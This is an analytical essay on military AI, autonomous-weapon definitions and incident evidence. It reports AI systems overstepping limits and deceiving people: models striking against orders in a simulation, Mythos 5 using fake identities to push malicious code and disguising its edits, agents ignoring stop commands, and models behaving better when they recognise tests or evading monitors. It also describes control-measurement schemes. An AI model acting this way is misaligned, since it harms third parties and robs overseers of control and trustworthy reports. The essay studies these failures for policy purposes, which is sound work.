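Escalation by itself isn't a loss of control in the AI safety sense. If a general wants an aggressive plan and the model supplies one, the general is still in control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more relevant result from a 2025 study of 12 models, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A decision-support system couldn't launch a real strike unless someone had connected it to the missiles, and this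 result is a good reason not to connect it.

### Lavender

Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, is the best-known deployed system of this kind. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts.

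According to Responsible Statecraft, Israeli forces largely ignored the system's 10% false positive rate. If that rate means one in ten marked people wasn't a militant, a 20-second check would catch the mistake when the person was a woman, but not when the person was a man.

Blanchard and Bruun describe two other systems that Israel reportedly used alongside it: Habsora, which recommends targets, and "Where's Daddy?", which uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person has reached a particular place. People formally authorize the strikes, but Habsora is reportedly set up so that there are few obstacles between recommendation and attack.

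If an officer approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds and a missile then steers itself to that person, the missile presumably still qualifies for the exclusion in paragraph 25, because a human determined the specific target.

### Claude in the strikes on Iran

The US and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by The News, that the US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the Post said that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, provided coordinates and ranked them by importance.

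Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed some of what Maven did in a talk on 12 March, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said that Maven combined radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use. This goes beyond spotting targets and is at least a simple form of planning.

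Claude's role in this is less clear. Defense One (2026) warns against treating Claude as the planner, since it is only one part of Maven. Questions about AI grew after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, but the military's use of Claude in the campaign doesn't show that Claude picked the school.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The Trump administration banned Anthropic from government systems hours before the bombing began, according to The Decoder. The military kept using Claude, reportedly because it had become too important to remove.

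The ban followed a dispute about what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He said that current models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons, but didn't reject them in principle.

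This is a functional definition, much like the one in Geneva, and it has the same gap. Claude could suggest and rank hundreds of targets without breaching the limit, as long as officers approved the strikes.

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published a weaker limit. The limit bars the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so the limit could shrink without any change to the contract.

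### An agent that decides what officers see

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a person who approves a strike may have little influence on it. She is concerned about agents built on language models that combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other data for commanders. Older software follows preset rules about which data to trust and when to ask a person. An agent can decide these things as it goes, an ability she calls initiative.

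The agent also has to interpret its orders. In one of her examples, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Nobody has told the agent what would count as evidence, so it has to work that out, perhaps by noticing that three cameras picked up a colour that matches the hostage's clothes. Because of something in its memory, it may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer.

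Her argument has three steps:

1. Whatever else human judgment is for, it should at least be an important part of the explanation of why an army hit one target and not another.
2. That explanation depends heavily on how someone collected, filtered and combined the data.
3. If an agent does this work, neither the commander's intentions nor the developer's explain the outcome well enough, so human judgment fails even this modest requirement.

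Even when a person makes the final decision, a mistake can come from the choice of what information to show them. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the video that proves his alibi.

The comparison is persuasive about that case, but the same reasoning may also imply that commanders' judgment is irrelevant whenever they rely on human staff. Commanders have always relied on staff to decide what to show them, and we don't usually draw that conclusion. Davidovic could answer that a commander can question a staff officer and hold them responsible. A commander can question an AI agent too, but can't punish it, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. So her argument is strongest where officers have neither the time nor the means to check the underlying data.

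It also applies more clearly to systems that armies want than to those they are known to have. Her main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, and she says there is no public evidence that it runs on such agents. But Hegseth's January 2026 memo calls for agents in this role.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. Instead, she wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard, test these agents more thoroughly, and build in some limits that don't depend on the language model's interpretation.

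### What is an approval worth?

Approval protects people only if officers catch the software's mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun give two reasons why they might not. Officers may trust a machine's output over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias, and faster targeting leaves them less time to discover that civilians are present.

The officer's account of Lavender suggests that both can happen, but it covers only one system, and the Israeli military disputes it. The evidence from Iran is more ambiguous because the rate of targeting doesn't show how carefully people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if ten officers shared the work, each would have more than 14 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war began.

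Speed makes the reviewers' job harder even if they are as careful as before. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that 1,000 targets a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Suppose that an army used to consider 100 targets a day, that 10% were mistakes and that officers caught half of those. It would then attack five wrong targets a day. If it now considers 1,000 and the same share are mistakes, officers have to catch 95 of the 100 mistakes to keep the number of wrong attacks at five. These error rates are invented, but at any others, officers would still have to miss a much smaller share of the mistakes just to keep wrong attacks from rising. More accurate software would help, though it could also make officers less watchful, because they would rarely find anything wrong.

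An army could test how well its officers check recommended targets. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and an army could similarly add known civilian sites to the list of recommended targets during exercises. If officers approved most of these sites, the army would know that their approval was a poor safeguard against bad recommendations. Neither the Geneva text nor Directive 3000.09 requires such a test for a system that only advises.

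## Accidents with autonomous weapons and incidents with AI agents

In March 2003 an American missile crew approved a target that its computer had wrongly identified. The victims were British, and an official inquiry published what the crew had seen and how long it had to decide. Such inquiries are some of the best evidence of how weapons with automatic functions fail. Case reports on AI agents now exist too, though the agents in them had no weapons and killed nobody.

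### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot air-defence system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar tracks, then either waits for the crew's approval to fire or fires automatically.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

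The board found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about other aircraft in the area. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognize false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

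Ten days later a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command found that the system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Scharre, who led the drafting of the first Directive 3000.09, describes in his book *Army of None* how a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not mean for them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

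The Patriot presumably meets paragraph 25 because of its automatic mode. But the crew that shot down the Tornado looked at one track on a screen and decided to fire at it, so a government could argue that the exclusion for targets chosen by people applies to that shot. That argument would be much harder to make about White's aircraft, because nobody decided to shoot it. The definition could therefore cover the shooting of White's aircraft but not that of the Tornado, although both began when a computer misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

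Tests of planning, self-replication or situational awareness in the AI safety sense would have found nothing, because the Patriot has none of these abilities. Ordinary weapons tests could easily have missed the problem too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With up to 60 batteries operating, there were millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the system got one in a million wrong, we should expect two errors, but a test with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have a 99% chance of finding none.

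More realistic tests would have been more useful than larger ones. A trial with a failed transponder, missing radio links and a crew under time pressure would have recreated much of what went wrong with the Tornado.

### Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired a short burst along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Early press reports pointed to a possible software fault, and the accident is still a popular example of a robot weapon going out of control. But the South African inquiry, which reported in early 2008, blamed an undetected mechanical failure. The gun was reportedly under manual control at the time.

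Whether paragraph 25 covers the gun depends on the equipment attached to it. With a radar and a fire-control computer, the gun may be capable of finding and engaging an aircraft by itself, and under the chair's reading, only a system's capabilities matter. During the accident, though, the gun did not identify or select a target. A gun from the 1940s could have failed in much the same way, so Lohatla is weak evidence about autonomy. It is better evidence for the value of simple physical limits, since a metal stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other crews would have protected them whatever the cause.

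On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the aircraft for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the captain had made the wrong decision given the information available to the ship. The cruiser's combat system can also fire automatically, so it probably meets paragraph 25, but people chose this target. The accident is uncomfortably similar to the Tornado case, which the Navy had had two decades to learn from. An accident with a self-guided drone in Ukraine would be a more useful recent comparison, but there doesn't seem to be a public inquiry of similar quality into one.

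### Mythos 5 and the software project

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that built RepliBench, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

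In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

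The institute had given Mythos 5 the internet connection, so the model didn't break out of its test environment. This also wasn't a loss of control in the AI safety sense, because the institute stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. But the behaviour had started three days before that alert. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

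The task's design partly explains this behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told them to leave real people alone, and the institute said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

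### Would better information have stopped it?

Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 corrections and let the model continue in a simulation. The corrections indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

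Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers have such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

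The Patriot crew wanted to know whether the Tornado was friendly, so a working transponder would probably have saved it. Mythos 5, by contrast, had the relevant information in the replays and attacked anyway. Better sensors, clearer displays and other usual remedies for a bad classification might therefore do little for a weapon whose planner reasons this way.

The model in this incident also treated real people as part of a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry that models will recognize tests. A weapon that made the same error could treat a live mission as an exercise, although nobody has shown that the error would carry over from hacking to combat.

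### The capability tests

Paragraph 25 doesn't cover Mythos 5 in this incident, because the system included no weapon capable of killing anyone. The capability tests are only slightly more useful here. The incident happened during one of these tests, which measured how well models could hack. Such a test can show that a model has the skill for an attack like this, but not that it will choose a stranger as its victim. A long time horizon would have suggested that the model could continue the attack for days. RepliBench wouldn't have helped, because the model wasn't trying to copy itself.

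A test of propensity does detect the problem, but the institute built it afterwards. It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
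| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may have different causes. When they held back, Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be because more capable models can get past those obstacles. If they are right, a rise in capability can make a harmless propensity dangerous, and developers need to test both capability and propensity.

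GPT-6 Astra's figure is difficult to interpret because the model's output correctly identified the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The improvement in newer Claude models is also uncertain, because they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to identify the scenario as a possible alignment test and may have behaved better for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training.

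### Counting incidents on X

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for incidents outside tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain how they counted incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained certain words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
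2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest out of 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted against people's intentions or hidden something. Only 895 scored 5 or more.
4. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

The term "loss of control" overstates most of these incidents. Of the 698 incidents, 668 scored 5 or 6. A score of 5 means that misbehaviour is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report has credibility problems. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, the maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking him.

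Some other cases are more relevant to weapons. An agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring repeated commands to stop. Another agent, which was only allowed to plan, reportedly started a second agent with permission to make changes. The researchers list this under self-replication, but it falls far short of a model stealing its own weights. A third agent destroyed a company's online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions.

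Paragraph 25 covers none of these agents. A capability test wouldn't have flagged most of the incidents either, since deleting email takes very little ability. The email case would worry a weapons reviewer because the agent ignored stop commands. Testing whether an agent obeys stop commands halfway through a task would take few resources and would be more relevant to the deactivation duty than measuring its time horizon.

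The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, nearly a fivefold rise, while posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. This suggests that more discussion of AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. The rise could still reflect more people using agents, or people posting screenshots more often.

The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double the June total. That implies somewhat more than 150 cases in June, roughly half the count for the month to 12 March. If the counting rules stayed the same, cases fell sharply between March and June, so extrapolating from either jump would be a mistake.

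### Killing without planning, planning without a weapon

The Patriot missile systems and the Lohatla gun could not plan anything, but together they killed 12 people. Mythos 5 looked for other methods when the permitted ones seemed unavailable. It also invented people and hid what it had done, but none of this hurt anyone.

Much of the difference comes from what the systems have access to. Once a Patriot fires at the wrong target, the missile arrives in seconds and the people there can't stop it. The malicious code needed a maintainer's approval, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent, and no technical barrier was in place if that failed. Most of the harm in the Observatory's cases can also be undone, because agents mainly work with files and code that have backups.

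The cases also differ in what people lost control of. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the army lost control of a sub-goal when the battery shot down the Tornado. The battery would still have stopped if commanders had ordered it to. Mythos 5 stopped observing a limit on the whole task and kept working around obstacles to reach its goal. This is closer to what AI safety researchers fear, although the institute could still switch it off.

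No case on the public record combines the two problems. A weapon with Mythos 5's persistence might treat a rule against attacking a particular building as another obstacle, but this is a guess based on separate failures of two kinds of system. The weapons in the cases above had no planning ability, so the 12 deaths don't show whether planning matters.

### What case reports miss

A list of incidents can't provide a rate without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. The Observatory doesn't know how many tasks people gave to agents on the days it studied. Mythos 5 attacked a third party in nine of 43 runs, but those runs came from one exercise with open internet access and no filters, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary tasks.

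The number of incidents also depends heavily on what counts as one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for the Frontier Risk Report, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, compared with the Observatory's 698. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overstepped and deceived someone. None of the 44 involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the logs. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that succeeded would be less likely to appear in a catalogue.

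Even a developer with complete logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had left out. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A user who posts screenshots on X can't run a comparable search, and an army might keep its logs secret.

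A misleading explanation can also hide an incident from an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of these break-ins, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem legitimate.

Weapons have a different reporting problem. The dead in the Patriot cases were British and American, so powerful institutions noticed immediately and demanded explanations. But when an automatic weapon kills a farmer in a war zone, there may be no witness who knows what mode it was in. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which the panel described as a lethal autonomous weapon, against retreating fighters. The panel didn't establish whether the drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone. Without the weapon's logs, investigators may be unable to tell an autonomous attack from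 one that a pilot directed.

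## Proposals for changing the definitions, and the case against

Paragraph 25 leaves out an AI agent that plans strikes for officers to approve. It covers a self-copying cyber agent only if states accept that the agent is a weapon that can kill. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest ways to deal with such systems, or at least argue that governments should. There are also good arguments, some from the same papers, for keeping the functional definition as it is.

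### A base definition with modules

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that no single definition can serve every purpose. They first define autonomous systems in general as machine-based systems that, once activated, can find and carry out processes that serve a goal set by the person who deployed them, "without contemporaneous human input". They then define an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets without such input.

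The term "machine-based" excludes attack dogs and soldiers, who can also select and engage targets. Both definitions also include the words "if properly functioning", so a weapon whose targeting software has crashed still meets the definition.

Anyone who needs a more specific definition adds modules. The paper describes ten, covering matters such as the level of autonomy, the functions a system performs by itself, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it operates in cyberspace. A rule could then apply only to, say, anti-personnel weapons with a certain level of autonomy in tracking and engaging targets. Lundgren and Wood leave it to whoever writes the rule to define the levels.

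One module covers weapons that can rewrite their own programming, approaches or goals. Lundgren and Wood deliberately leave this ability out of the base definition. They argue that an army couldn't test such a weapon adequately or limit its effects as the law requires. Making self-learning part of the definition would therefore make every autonomous weapon illegal and settle the debate in advance. A separate module instead identifies weapons that states may want to ban early.

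The agent that plans strikes is an autonomous system under this scheme, because officers approve its strikes but take no part in its planning. It isn't an autonomous weapon, since it has no weapon, but a regulator could still describe it precisely. The self-copying cyber agent can count as an autonomous weapon, because the base definition doesn't require a weapon to kill or to use physical force. None of the ten modules mentions copying, though Lundgren and Wood expect other people to add modules.

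Lundgren and Wood's phrase "if properly functioning" is also useful for thinking about loss of control. Under their definition, a cyber agent that abandons its orders would still be an autonomous system, because it would serve its deployer's goal if it worked properly. NATO's definition, read literally, stops applying to a system that breaks out of its parameters.

But the scheme only provides a vocabulary and imposes no duties. States would still have to agree on which combinations of modules need special rules, which is much of what they already argue about in Geneva.

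### Extra rules for systems that depend on AI

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want more oversight of military systems that meet two criteria:

- The system can't function without machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, and these create risks specific to AI. Examples include misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, changing behaviour after deployment and performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
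- At least one capability that requires AI contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with some autonomy and "with or without human oversight".

The second criterion covers the agent that plans strikes, even if an officer approves every strike. The paper's list of existing systems includes Lavender and Project Maven, which only advise. The cyber agent qualifies only if its attacks count as lethal force, so paragraph 25's uncertainty about cyber weapons remains.

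Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their criteria behaviour-based, but the first one depends partly on what is inside the machine. They leave out the Israeli Harpy, a 1980s drone that homes in on radars, because its simple tracking is predictable. The criteria would presumably also exclude the Patriot of 2003, although it killed three people. They therefore make sense as an addition to paragraph 25 but would be a poor replacement for it. They also give an agent that can plan for a month the same classification as one that can plan for an hour.

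For systems that meet both criteria, the paper recommends shared standards for testing, including how well a system must perform when conditions change. Governments would use their own staff for the testing, so they wouldn't have to reveal secret details. A voluntary international body would revise the standards over time, because a fixed treaty couldn't keep up.

The paper also recommends banning "AI generals", meaning systems that issue battlefield commands to soldiers. It is unclear whether the ban would cover the planning agent. The paper describes AI generals as also making strategic recommendations, but the proposed ban mentions only commands. An army could argue that the officer gives the commands, even if that officer approves everything the agent recommends.

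### Measuring control while an agent works

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, doesn't propose a new definition of autonomous weapons. The paper instead proposes measuring how much control people have over a military AI agent at any given moment. It identifies six ways for control to fail, each with its own measure:

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | How closely its interpretations match the intended meanings |
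| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans so that little changes | Share of the intended change that actually occurs |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over its operator's | Largest gap between their levels of confidence on any key question |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps add up to something nobody can undo | How much of a preset "irreversibility budget" is left |
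| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Time since the last confirmed briefing |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent makes others defensive, until the group stops responding | Share of agents that answer test commands and follow their orders |

Sahoo converts each measure to a score between 0 and 1. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

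CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

This way, five good scores can't make up for a bad one. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs approval for each action, and below 0.2 it must enter a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent can't bypass them through its own reasoning.

In an invented example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing while an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander tells them to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40% of the intended change. The six scores are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The overall score is the lowest of these, 0.58, so the drones lose some of their autonomy.

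But the 0.58 comes from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, not from the disobedience. Sahoo divides the 40% by a target of 60%, which gives a correction score of 0.67, and that would also have been the overall score if the beliefs had matched. A drone that ignored most of an order would then have faced closer monitoring but no restrictions. With a target of 100%, its correction score would have been 0.4, low enough to restrict it. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration.

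Most of the measures suit the agent that plans strikes, because they don't require it to have a weapon. Suppose a general tells the agent to spare a bridge that refugees are using. The agent agrees, then recommends bombing the roads at both ends. The correction measure is designed to detect this. The irreversibility budget is less helpful because it counts the agent's own actions, so a recommendation might use none of the budget even if an officer approves it and people die.

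The cyber agent is harder to measure. If eight known copies respond to test commands and a ninth is running undetected on someone else's server, the army still records a score of 8/8. The outside software can also restrict copies only on computers that the army controls.

The test commands, which Sahoo calls control probes, have to look exactly like routine orders. Otherwise a model that recognizes tests could obey the probes and resist real orders. An enemy might also lower the scores to make an army restrict agents that were working properly.

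### The neglected cyber agent

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the debates over military AI ethics and AI safety have both overlooked a plausible route to loss of control. They say that people who study the ethics of military AI concentrate on physical weapons and on who is responsible when a machine kills, while AI safety researchers worry mostly about losing control of a future superintelligence and are vague about how it would do damage.

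Dubber and Lazar compare a rogue physical weapon to an industrial accident, because it soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. A military cyber agent doesn't need any of these. If it spread copies of itself across the internet, defenders would have to find every copy and might never know whether they had. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that a state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They also concede that running a large model in pieces on distant computers would be slow and hard to coordinate, although they expect engineers to make progress on this within a few years.

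The complaint about the weapons debate is largely fair, because Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber tools and the delegates in Geneva asked only whether such tools are lethal. The complaint about AI safety is weaker, because AI developers had already named self-replication as a danger in 2023.

Dubber and Lazar criticize the weapons debate for neglecting cyber agents, but they don't suggest adding them to the definition of an autonomous weapon, and they give good reasons to doubt that a ban would work. A state that let inspectors examine its cyber weapons would reveal the security flaws that the weapons exploit, and others could then fix those flaws. Stolen code also spreads more easily than uranium. They worry, too, that a ban could make defenders complacent.

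### The risk of narrowing the definition

The basic argument for a functional definition is that it covers weapons like the Patriot, which killed people without any ability to plan.

The ICRC called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" in August 2026. It wanted to add rules, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but proposed putting them among the prohibitions and duties and leaving the definition unchanged. The ICRC wrote this before the last week of changes, so its praise may not apply to the final wording. Human Rights Watch saw the final text and, despite its complaints, considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

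The ICRC has reason to worry about a narrower definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 2* reports that Singapore wanted "lethal" weapons to mean those "designed to kill", while Israel, South Korea and the United States supported other restrictive readings. Norway objected that covering only weapons designed to kill people would limit the class to anti-personnel systems.

Requiring an extra capability could narrow the definition in the same way. If a weapon had to be able to select targets *and* plan a day ahead, a manufacturer could escape the rules by limiting the planner to 23 hours. China's five characteristics had this flaw. The objection is decisive against requiring an extra capability, but it doesn't apply to a definition that covers any system that can select and engage targets *or* has the capability.

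Widening the definition also has drawbacks. Lundgren and Wood already consider paragraph 25 far too broad, because a system that shoots only at missiles is still "capable of" killing someone if the debris lands on a town. They also point out that "select" and "engage" could describe a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and sends them messages. If the definition covered software without a weapon, reluctant governments would have a better excuse to reject the whole text.

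There is a similar debate in Washington. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions.

### Would capability terms last?

A treaty that set numerical thresholds would soon be out of date. The GGE has until 2028 to draft an instrument. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow about 48-fold in two years. A threshold that only the best AI planners meet today might cover almost every AI agent by the time the instrument is finished.

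This is a good objection to putting numbers in a treaty but a weak one to naming capabilities, because descriptions in words stay current longer. "Able to copy itself to other computers without human help" would mean much the same in 2028 as it does now. The EU code names abilities like this and leaves the exact levels to developers. States could name an ability in a treaty and let a standing body, like the one Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, set and revise the levels.

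Compliance would also be hard to verify. A government could hide a planner's real ability, and a model that detects an inspection might perform below its ability. But paragraph 25 has much the same problem. An inspector who sees a drone fire without approval learns that it has that ability, but seeing a drone wait for approval doesn't rule the ability out. Two drones may look identical even if only one has the software to choose its own targets. Verification is therefore a serious problem for any rule about military software, and it gives the functional definition only a modest advantage.

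### Reopening the text

The political objection is harder to answer. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the Review Conference in November. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both had been removed by half past three, and the parties eventually agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold clearly wants a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, but even a neutral reader would conclude that the consensus is fragile.

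A government that rejects the word "negotiate" will probably not accept "self-replication". Reopening paragraph 25 would also give other states a chance to withdraw the concessions they made in September. China, India and Israel, for example, could ask again for a test based on what a weapon was designed to do.

Supporters of change can reply that subparagraph (c) expressly leaves paragraph 25 open. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the subparagraph to mean that paragraph 25 is "without prejudice to future understandings". Supporters could also cite the GGE's 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that report called it crucial to consider how the technology might develop when characterizing these weapons.

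But (c) makes a change possible without making it easier to agree on. It could also be used to narrow the definition as well as widen it, since the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 allowed for excluding some systems later. As long as every state has a veto, the risk of losing what is already in paragraph 25 is a good reason not to reopen it to add capability terms.

### Capabilities as triggers for duties

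States could leave paragraph 25 as it is and add duties for weapons with particular capabilities. This avoids narrowing the class, because a new duty can't remove a weapon from it. Lundgren and Wood's modules would suit this approach well. For example, one paragraph could apply only to autonomous weapons that can rewrite their own programming, and another only to those that can copy their software to other machines.

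The duties themselves could be fairly simple:

- A weapon that can copy itself may do so only onto machines that its commander has listed, and any limit on the number of attacks applies to all the copies together.
- A weapon that replans during a mission must pass a test of whether corrections really change what it does, using a measure like Sahoo's.
- If a general-purpose model chooses the targets, the legal review must check whether the model recognizes tests.

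These would need consensus too, and states weakened several duties in the final week of the September talks. But the measure on mission parameters in paragraph 36(d) survived, which is some evidence that states will accept a rule about what a weapon may change by itself. A state that fears a broad definition might also more readily accept a duty that applies to only a few advanced weapons.

This is probably the best way to deal with weapons that already meet paragraph 25, but it does nothing about the planning agent at headquarters and may do nothing about the cyber agent either.

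### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has a separate track on military AI, which may be a better place to address the planning agent. In December 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on AI in the military domain, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe recent UN discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI.

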